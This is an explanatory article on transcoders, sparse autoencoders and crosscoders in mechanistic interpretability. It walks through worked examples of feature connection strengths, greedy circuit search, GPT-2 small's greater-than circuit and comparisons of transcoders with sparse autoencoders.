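# Transcoders, crosscoders and model diffing: explaining language models and finding what changed between them

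## What are these tools for, and what do they build on?

Transcoders, crosscoders and model diffing are methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation as well as its outputs. Researchers use them to study how a language model computes its answers and what a round of training changed inside it. Nobody can work out either one just by looking at the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

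Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of an earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, and researchers now use crosscoders for model diffing. To follow this work, readers need some familiarity with sparse autoencoders and the parts of a language model that researchers apply them to.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers: they turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,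 write the work of one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add their output to the vector at each token. This vector, known as the residual stream, is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. In the Pythia models, which interpretability researchers often use, the two parts run in parallel on the same input, but the sum works the same way. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part takes it as input. For a fixed input, most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a researcher can still split the stream at any depth into the contributions of single components.

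An MLP layer first multiplies its input by a matrix, usually producing a much wider vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the middle vector are the layer's neurons. A model's activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given text.

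Developers usually train a model in stages. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or on rewards for good answers. A chat model is a model fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the architecture, so the models before and after it have the same layers with the same widths. A researcher can run the same text through both and compare their activations token by token. Model diffing continues a long line of work on comparing neural networks, and the term most often refers to this kind of comparison.

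### Neurons and superposition

The neuron is an obvious candidate for the unit of explanation, and some neurons have a plain meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gurnee and colleagues that found neurons in the Pythia models that respond to French text. Switching off one of these neurons raised the loss, the model's error at predicting the next token, by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Many other neurons are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, so a list of what each neuron does explains little.

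One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so any further concepts must use directions that overlap with others, and a single neuron takes part in representing many concepts. This overlap causes interference, because a readout of one concept also picks up a little of the concepts that overlap with it. Interference does little harm when concepts are rare. If each of two unrelated concepts appears on one token in a hundred, they appear together on only one in ten thousand, and a nonlinear readout can be right on almost all the others.

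Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Suppose two concepts each align with a different neuron, so their directions are at right angles. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, as Shi and colleagues do, makes both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions remain at right angles. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also warn that dictionary methods can produce readable features where there is no superposition. A further assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. This holds well for some concepts, but others have curved or otherwise nonlinear representations.

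### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active features. Researchers choose one site in the model, for instance the residual stream after a certain layer, record the activation vectors there over a large body of text, and train the SAE on those vectors. For an activation vector h it computes

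z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

where ĥ is the reconstruction, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. The vector z has many more entries than h, and each entry is the activation of one feature. A row of E is that feature's encoder vector: its dot product with h, plus an offset, sets how strongly the feature activates. The matching column of D is the decoder vector, the direction that the feature writes when it is active. So the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few decoder vectors, and the whole collection of features is the dictionary.

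Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much a unit of feature activation must reduce the error to lower the total loss. The SAE could lower the penalty without making z any sparser by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, so researchers usually fix the length of each decoder vector at one.

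This loss has no term for what a feature means, so researchers work that out after training, mainly by reading the passages on which the feature activates most. Some researchers, including Shi and colleagues, prefer the word "latent" to "feature" because they still have to establish whether a dictionary element matches anything the model itself uses.

This example, adapted from their survey, is small enough to calculate by hand. The activations have two dimensions, and the dictionary has three features. The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which have length one and are at 120 degrees to each other. The encoder vectors are the same three vectors, the offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1.

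Suppose only the first feature's concept is present, with strength 2, so h = (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so z is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0). The loss is 0.2, which comes entirely from the penalty. Three concepts fit into two dimensions here because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it.

If the first two concepts are both present with strength 2, their sum is h = (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), half as long as it should be. The squared error is 1 and the loss is 1.2. A trained SAE could have different encoder vectors and offsets that reconstruct this input better. No encoder vectors or offsets help when all three concepts are present with equal strength, because the three arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no concept is present.

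### Three rules for sparsity

The penalty in the loss above is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute feature activations. It is a substitute for the number of active features, which researchers would rather limit. That number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't minimize it directly.

Training with the substitute produces activations that are too small, even when the dictionary has the right direction. Researchers call this bias shrinkage. In the first calculation above, lowering the first feature's activation from 2 to 1.95 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty from 0.2 to 0.195. The total loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1975, so training favors the smaller activation.

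TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to SAEs, removes the penalty and keeps only the k largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero. The researcher picks the number of active features directly; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range. The drawback is that a comma gets as many features as a dense technical term. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes the average number of active features per token. Suppose k = 1 and a batch has two tokens, one with values 0.3, 0 and 0 and the other with values 1, 1 and 0. TopK keeps the 0.3 and one of the 1s, while BatchTopK keeps both 1s and nothing on the first token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. A related design, JumpReLU, learns a separate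 threshold for each feature.

All these rules leave some problems unsolved. Some features are "dead", meaning they never activate. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90 per cent of a very wide TopK dictionary can be dead, although Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Pressure towards sparsity can also make a feature miss cases that fit its general pattern. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" activates instead. Instability is the most troublesome problem for comparing models. When researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data with different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues. They advise treating a dictionary as one workable decomposition among several.

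### How researchers score a dictionary

Two numbers describe the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction quality. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Researchers report them together because more active features usually improve the reconstruction.

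A good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary contains the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained dictionaries with 3,200 features on those activations. In one setting, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the features. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in that setting, so recovery can depend on a detail of the training method that the explained variance does not reflect.

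Other measures are based on the model's behaviour. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To test a dictionary, a researcher measures the model's cross-entropy on a body of text, replaces the original activations with the dictionary's output, and measures again. The increase shows how much the dictionary's errors damage prediction. Some papers convert it into "loss recovered", the percentage of the damage from wiping out the activations that is avoided by using the dictionary's output instead. These percentages are not comparable between papers that wipe out activations by setting them to zero and papers that set them to their average.

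Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the token that actually followed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions before the replacement (p) and after it (q) by summing p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It therefore also reflects shifts in probability among the other tokens, which may leave cross-entropy unchanged.

Automated interpretability scores assess how readable features are. One language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, and the score measures how well a model can predict the feature's activations on other passages from that description alone. Researchers can score thousands of features this way, but a high score is weak evidence that training has found anything. Korznikov and colleagues kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest on real activations.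 These partly trained SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces some internal activations with values from another run, and measures the change in some output, such as the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the replacement values might come from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If swapping one component's activations moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Ablation instead sets the activations to zero or to their average.

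In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text, then checks whether the text changes as the feature's description predicts. If it does, the vector's direction has an effect, but it may not be all that the model uses. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures inside the model may also matter for refusal.

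### Four tools compared

An SAE describes a model's state at one site, but not how the model computed that state. Tracing how one SAE feature affects another through an MLP layer can require accounting for an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues turned to the transcoder because of this difficulty. A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it is trained to produce the MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

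SAEs are also awkward for comparing models. If a researcher trains one on each of two models and matches up their features, real differences between the models are mixed with differences that come only from training the SAEs separately. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single set of features for all the activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic that they called preliminary. They treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the same family, and also describe early experiments with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to many. The four tools differ in what they take as input and what they are trained to reproduce.

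| Tool | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations at one site in one model | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one component, usually an MLP layer | The output of that component |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | All of those activations, with a separate decoder vector for each layer or model |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | For each feature, the residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers |

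## How does a transcoder replace part of a language model?

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as continuing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. To describe a circuit in terms of features, a researcher has to work out how much each feature contributes to later features. Attention and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions are easy to separate. Working out one feature's contribution to another is harder when the path between them runs through an MLP layer.

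### The obstacle for sparse autoencoders

Suppose one SAE describes the activations before an MLP layer and another describes the activations after it. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the experiments below, 3,072 neurons lie between these two sets of activations.

A researcher can still measure how much an earlier feature affects a later one on a given text, either by activation patching or by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the slope of the later feature with respect to it. But this slope changes from text to text. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 3), where p and q are the activations of two earlier features. If p is 2 and q is 0, the neuron is off, and a small increase in p has no effect. If both are 2, the neuron is on, and a small increase in p raises its output by the same amount.

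In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, patching on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames, before the MLP layer, helps to activate some feature after it. We can't tell from this one measurement whether an English surname would activate the later feature too, or whether the later feature could stay off on another text with a Polish surname. Averaging over many texts gives a more general number, but it no longer describes what mattered on any one of them. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a method that provides both an "input-invariant" description, which holds for the model as a whole, and an "input-dependent" one for the text at hand.

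### Architecture and training

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE. If x is the input to an MLP layer, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + c

The letters have the same meaning as in the SAE equations. Training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The transcoder loss has the same L1 penalty as the SAE loss and differs only in its target, which is the MLP layer's output instead of x. The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Afterward, a researcher can replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and run the rest of the model as before, although this introduces some reconstruction error.

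Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that makes 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. In their comparison, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs. They trained each transcoder for it on 60 million tokens of web text, which took about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor for GPT-2 small and about three and a half hours for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training sets have since grown to up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Some later designs, called skip transcoders, add a linear path from input to output.

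Li and colleagues had already put code for transcoders, which they called "MLP stretchers", in a public repository in 2023. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton and colleagues described three experiments with sparse networks that predict later activations from earlier ones. One was the MLP transcoder, and another tried to do the same for an attention layer. They found interpretable features but couldn't yet tell whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. They expected transcoders to make circuit analysis much easier, because a feature's input and output weights would both connect directly to the residual stream.

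*Sparse MLP Distillation* reports less encouraging results on a two-layer model trained on short children's stories. In the new network, 29 per cent of features had decoder vectors that nearly matched those of single neurons in the original, and the reconstruction error was about three times that of an SAE. A feature that copies a neuron is no easier to understand than the neuron itself, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features in current transcoders are also neurons "in disguise".

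### How one feature contributes to another

The main result of Dunefsky and colleagues takes only a few lines of algebra. Let e′ be the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer's transcoder, b′ its offset, and x′ the residual stream that reaches it. Its activation is

ReLU(e′ · x′ + b′)

While the feature is active, ReLU leaves the value unchanged, so everything except the constant b′ comes from e′ · x′. The vector x′ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. An earlier MLP layer therefore contributes e′ · MLP(x). If that layer's transcoder is a good approximation, its output can stand in for MLP(x):

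e′ · MLP(x) ≈ z₁ (d₁ · e′) + z₂ (d₂ · e′) + … + c · e′

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the decoder vectors of the earlier transcoder. Each earlier feature has its own term in the sum:

contribution of feature i = zᵢ × (dᵢ · e′)

The activation zᵢ varies with the text, but the dot product dᵢ · e′ depends only on the trained transcoders, so a researcher can calculate it once, without running the model.

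In an invented two-dimensional example, the later feature has encoder vector (2, 1) and offset −2. The decoder vectors of three earlier features are (0.6, 0.8) for Polish surnames, (0.8, −0.6) for English surnames and (0, −1) for street names. The fixed connection strengths are the dot products of these vectors with (2, 1), which are 2, 1 and −1. The table applies these strengths to three texts, assuming that nothing else in the residual stream affects the later feature.

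| Activations on the text | Contributions | Sum with offset | Later feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surname 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| English surname 4, street name 1 | 4 and −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polish surname 3, street name 5 | 6 and −5 | −1 | 0 |

A researcher can answer both questions about the surname feature from the connection strengths. English surnames can activate the later feature, though less strongly than Polish ones, and a Polish surname in a street name may not activate it. A researcher using SAEs on either side of an MLP layer would have had to come across suitable texts to learn this.

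A transcoder is still nonlinear, because each of its features has its own ReLU. A path through several features carries a signal only when all of them are active, which depends on the text. The method gives a fixed strength for each single step along the path.

A strong connection may also not matter in practice. With tens of thousands of features in a space of 768 dimensions, many decoder and encoder vectors overlap by accident, and a feature that never activates in the relevant contexts contributes nothing in them, however large its dot product. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. One feature in layer 21 activates on insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. One of its strongest connections is to an earlier feature for questions and lists of frequently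 asked questions.

### Paths through attention

The formula so far covers contributions at a single token position. Information also moves between positions through attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. For each pair of positions, a head computes an attention score, which sets how much the source token s contributes to the head's output at the destination token t. The head also multiplies x_s, the residual stream at s, by a fixed matrix W, usually called the OV matrix. Its output at t is the sum of score(t, s) × W x_s over all source tokens.

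The contribution from source token s to the later feature is therefore

score(t, s) × (Wᵀ e′) · x_s

The vector Wᵀ e′ acts as an encoder vector at the source position. A researcher can take its dot product with the decoder vector of any feature in a still earlier layer, as before. Suppose W swaps the two coordinates in the invented example. The encoder vector (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), and its dot product with the Polish-surname decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2. If the surname feature has activation 3 and the attention score is 0.5, the feature contributes 0.5 × 3 × 2.2 = 3.3.

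The method fixes the attention scores at their values from the run on a given text, so it traces what information a head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token. A feature whose only role is to direct a head's attention to the right surname would be missing from the circuit, even if the behaviour fails without it. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Layer normalisation needs a similar simplification, because it rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on everything in the stream. The simplification is to multiply by a constant instead, estimated from the lengths of the vector before and after normalisation. Earlier work by Dunefsky and Cohan suggested that this approximation is reasonable. The constant is the same for all direct contributions to one feature at one token, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

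### From features to words

Connection strengths relate features to other features, but a researcher also needs to relate features to text. The model starts by placing a vector for each token, called its embedding, in the residual stream. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each embedding in the vocabulary gives one score per token, and Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores the feature's de-embedding. A high score means that the token directly pushes the feature toward activating, before any other component has acted.

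For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top five tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted it as a feature that generally activates on Polish surnames. This label is a judgement and doesn't fit every token, since "-oglu" is a Turkish ending and "-chenko" a Ukrainian one. Later papers also examine how a feature affects the model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* lists the tokens whose output vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with a feature's decoder vector. The feature directly makes these tokens more or less likely as the next word.

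De-embeddings work best in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little apart from the token's own embedding. In later layers, most of what activates a feature comes from other components. Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on forms of the word "all". Its top de-embedding tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activated the feature when run through the model. One of its main sources was a feature in layer 18, whose de-embedding did include "all", "All" and "ALL".

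A procedure called WeightLens builds on this observation. It collects candidate tokens from the feature's own de-embedding and from earlier features with unusually strong connections to it, then keeps the candidates that activate the feature when the model processes them alone. It found at least one such token, and so a description, for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Many of the other features respond to a context and have no token that reliably activates them. The descriptions can also be incomplete. For a feature that activates on Python code for drawing graphs, WeightLens kept "receptor", which activates the feature on its own, and rejected "plots", which activates it only in the right context.

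### Finding a circuit step by step

Every layer has thousands of features, so there are too many paths leading to a feature to list them all. Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search that starts from one feature on one token of one text and keeps only the strongest paths at each stage.

1. Run the model on the text and store its activations.
2. Calculate the contribution of every earlier transcoder feature at that token, of every earlier attention head from each source token, and of the token's embedding.
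3. Keep the N largest contributions. Each is now a path with one step.
4. For the component at the end of each path, calculate what contributed to it in turn, and extend the path by its largest contributors.
5. Compare all the extended paths and keep the best N. Repeat the extension until the paths reach the chosen length.
6. Merge the paths into one graph. If a component appears in several distinct paths, add up its contributions, but count a stretch that paths have in common only once.

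Step 4 needs a new target vector. If the path has reached a transcoder feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector d, the new target is (d · e′) e. In the invented example, the Polish-surname feature connects to the later feature with strength 2, so raising its activation by 1 raises the later feature by 2. If the path has reached an attention head, the new target is Wᵀ e′ multiplied by the attention score.

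The search takes little compute, but it drops a path whose first step is weak even when the later steps are strong. The published version also ranks contributions by value, with negative ones at the bottom, so it would drop the street-name feature from the example. Explaining why a feature stayed off would require a different ranking. The graph also omits the transcoders' reconstruction error unless the researcher adds separate nodes for it.

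Each search covers only one text, as does each attribution graph in later work. To make a general claim, Dunefsky and colleagues combined the search with connection strengths and de-embeddings. They tested this combination on features whose meaning they didn't know.

### A feature identified without its examples

Researchers normally start by reading the passages that activate a feature most, form an impression of the feature and then look for a circuit. That impression can influence which parts of the circuit they notice. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine "blind" case studies on features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They could use activations, circuits and anything they calculated from the weights, but they couldn't read the texts and knew each text and token only by number.

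One of the features was tc8[355], feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder (counting from zero). Of 12,800 texts, 11 activated it with a strength above 11. The greedy search used text 5701, where the feature's activation reached 11.91 at token 37.

Some of the strongest contributions came from token 37 through two first-layer features, tc0[16632] and tc0[9188], whose de-embeddings consisted of variants of the semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its strongest connections to the first layer were to the same two features. These features indicated that token 37 was a semicolon.

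Next they followed the paths through attention heads to earlier tokens. At token 36 they found a feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1966, and at token 31 they found one for an opening bracket. The contribution at token 35 came from a feature in layer 6. Its own de-embedding would have been a poor guide, so they looked at the two first-layer features most strongly connected to it. One had top tokens such as "kowski" and "owicz", and the other had English names such as Burnett and Hawkins, so they concluded that the layer 6 feature represented surnames. Together, the bracket, surname, year and semicolon suggested an academic citation.

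A second text gave a similar pattern. One of its features had "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" among its top tokens. The researchers settled on the hypothesis that this feature responded to semicolons in citations before they read the examples. The second text contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fitted the hypothesis.

Many of these examples have a comma before the year, but no comma feature had appeared in the circuits. In the Poeck text, the search had found "ck" at token 34 and the year at token 36, so token 35 must have been the comma. The surname feature was active there, presumably because attention had already moved information about the name forward. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the comma matters by running the model on a citation with and without it. They repeated the test with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers,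 and did the same with a second feature, tc8[235], which activates on the word "caught".

| Feature | Text | Activation in the original model | Activation with transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| tc8[355] | (Leisman, 1976; | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| tc8[355] | (Leisman 1976; | 12.13 | 4.91 |
| tc8[235] | He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| tc8[235] | He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The comma makes almost no difference, so it was correct to leave it out of the circuit. But the last column shows that with transcoders in the earlier layers, the citation feature has less than half its normal activation. The original model separates "was caught" from "caught the ball" almost completely. The transcoders lose most of that distinction, so a circuit built from them can't explain the part they lose.

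Dunefsky and colleagues graded their own guesses as five successes, two near successes and two failures. One success was a prediction that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. For tc8[235], a near success, they expected past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but the feature responded only to forms of "caught". In one failure, they guessed that a feature represented "biology" as a field of study, but it covered the sciences more broadly. In the other, they expected phrases like "with a total estimated", which matched many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones.

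The studies were also less blind than they appear from the rules. First-layer features often stand for single tokens, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the text. In the tc8[355] study, the search had found first-layer features for "P" and "ck", two pieces of the name Poeck. Seven of the nine studies, including both failures, followed a stricter rule against looking at which first-layer features were active. Four of the five successes were among these seven, and they are better evidence for the method than the citation study, although nine features from one layer of a small model are a small sample.

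### The greater-than circuit

The second kind of test used a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it favours two-digit numbers above 37. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this behaviour and analysed that MLP neuron by neuron, so Dunefsky and colleagues could compare a description in transcoder features with one in neurons.

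A greedy search on a single prompt gave high attributions to layer-10 features, which received their input through attention head 1 in layer 9. This agreed with the earlier account. The next step was to look for the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", with YY running from 00 to 99.

For these features, they traced connections back through the attention head to the first layer, once using the activations on the prompts and once using only the weights. Both times, the strongest connections led to first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. The result from the weights is more striking because it involved no prompts, and only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

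To find out how the features affect the answer, they used direct logit attribution. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A feature's direct effect on a logit is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the token's output vector. They plotted this effect for all 100 two-digit numbers, next to a score for how strongly each number activates the feature. The three features that varied most each respond to years in a certain range, raise the scores of the years that follow and lower the scores of the years before. A few such features with different ranges would be enough to perform an approximate "greater than".

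Dunefsky and colleagues compared the features with neurons using a measure from Hanna and colleagues. The logits of the 100 two-digit tokens are converted into probabilities that sum to one, and the score is the total probability of all later years minus the total probability of the rest. If later years receive 0.9 in total and the others 0.1, the score is 0.8. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the features and the neurons by how much they varied over the prompts, set all but the top k to zero and calculated the average score for each k from 1 to 100.

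With fewer than 24 components, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, though never all of it, while neurons needed many more components to reach the same level. Adding the 24th feature, tc10[5315], sharply lowered the score. A plot of its effect on the logits shows that it raises all the years about equally, which the paper suggests may be why it does harm. The paper also includes the curve redrawn without this feature.

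That explanation looks incomplete. Adding the same amount to all 100 logits leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged, so an even boost can't change the score. The feature might worsen the score through the final normalisation, where a large extra vector would shrink the effect of all the others, or through small differences in how much it boosts each year.

The comparison may also put neurons at a slight disadvantage. Most transcoder features are at zero on any given token, so setting them to zero usually changes nothing. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out, neurons are seldom at zero, so setting thousands of them to zero moves the layer far from its normal state. Setting each neuron to its average value instead would show how much of the gap comes from using zero.

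## Do transcoders explain a model better than sparse autoencoders?

Researchers tracing a circuit through an MLP layer already have a reason to use transcoders, because SAEs give no fixed connection strengths across the layer. Whether transcoders also explain the model better depends on the standard, and a dictionary can do well on one standard and badly on another. One standard is readability: whether a person or a language model can tell from example passages what a feature responds to. Another is behaviour: whether the model still predicts text well when the dictionary's output replaces the original activations. The hardest to check is faithfulness: whether the dictionary computes its output the same way the model does.

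### Readable features

Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE for the same layer's MLP input, and shuffled them. They then read the passages that activated each feature most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE, and recorded whether they saw a pattern.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
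| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A gap of three features in 50 could easily be chance, and Dunefsky and colleagues claim only that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable. They also noted that, of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE seemed to respond to a single token whatever its context, compared with 6 from the transcoder. Researchers can learn little from such a feature beyond which token is present. Both comparisons cover only one layer of one model.

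Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used automated scores instead and found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, computed such scores by basing each feature's description on 40 passages and testing it on 100 others, half of which activated the feature. In the "detection" test, a language model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in the "fuzzing" test it judges whether a highlighted token does.

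The average of these scores depends on how the features are weighted. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders with binary ones, whose features are either fully on or off. When every feature counted equally, the binary ones scored as well or better. When features were weighted by how often they activate, the binary ones often scored worse, because some of their unreadable features activated extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. This experiment compared only transcoders, but the choice of weighting could also change a comparison with SAEs.

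Quirke and colleagues also sorted features into groups by score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and ablated one group at a time. The model's cross-entropy rose by a similar amount for every group except the two with very high scores. For most features, then, readability is only weakly related to how much the model's predictions depend on them.

Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference between transcoders and SAEs on two other tests. One measured feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature has taken them over. The other was sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few features can distinguish texts that contain a given concept from texts that don't.

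A tie on sparse probing is weak evidence, because a neuron can help to detect a phrase without representing it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied sparse probing to 1,500 two-word phrases, using both transcoder features and the model's own neurons, and keeping only the strongest neurons on each token. The neurons reached an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers looked at the passage that activated each chosen neuron most, the neuron was responding to the phrase in almost no cases. The chosen transcoder features responded to it in 75.6 per cent of cases. Transcoders therefore have an advantage on very specific concepts.

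### Preserving the model's behaviour

For the test of behaviour, Dunefsky and colleagues used SAEs trained on MLP outputs, a different kind from the SAE they had rated for readability. They trained several transcoders and SAEs on each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, varying the sparsity penalty, and plotted the rise in cross-entropy against the average number of active features. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

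This is a good result for the transcoder, which has the harder task because, unlike the SAE, it never receives the output it has to produce. But Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. They warn that the SAEs might have come out ahead with better settings.

SAEs do sometimes come out ahead. As Quirke and colleagues note, plain transcoders sometimes have a higher reconstruction loss than SAEs. Paulo and colleagues removed this cost by adding a linear path from input to output, which makes a skip transcoder:

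z = TopK(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + S x + c

The matrix S starts at zero, and training adjusts it along with the other parameters. Paulo and colleagues found that adding the path through S lowered the reconstruction loss without affecting interpretability.

The path helps because a sparse code is poor at imitating a linear map that acts on many dimensions at once. If the same 32 features stay active, a small change in the input can move the output only along combinations of their 32 decoder vectors. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so if an MLP layer applies a simple linear map to all of them, such as shrinking the whole vector a little, 32 features can reproduce only a small part of that map.

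Suppose an MLP layer with two dimensions halves its input and also adds (0, 3) when a rare concept is present, and the transcoder can activate only one feature at a time. The correct output for the input (4, 2) is (2, 1), which a feature writing in that direction could produce. But the input (2, 4) needs a different feature, and so does an input in any other direction. If the skip connection S does the halving, the dictionary needs only one feature, for the rare concept.

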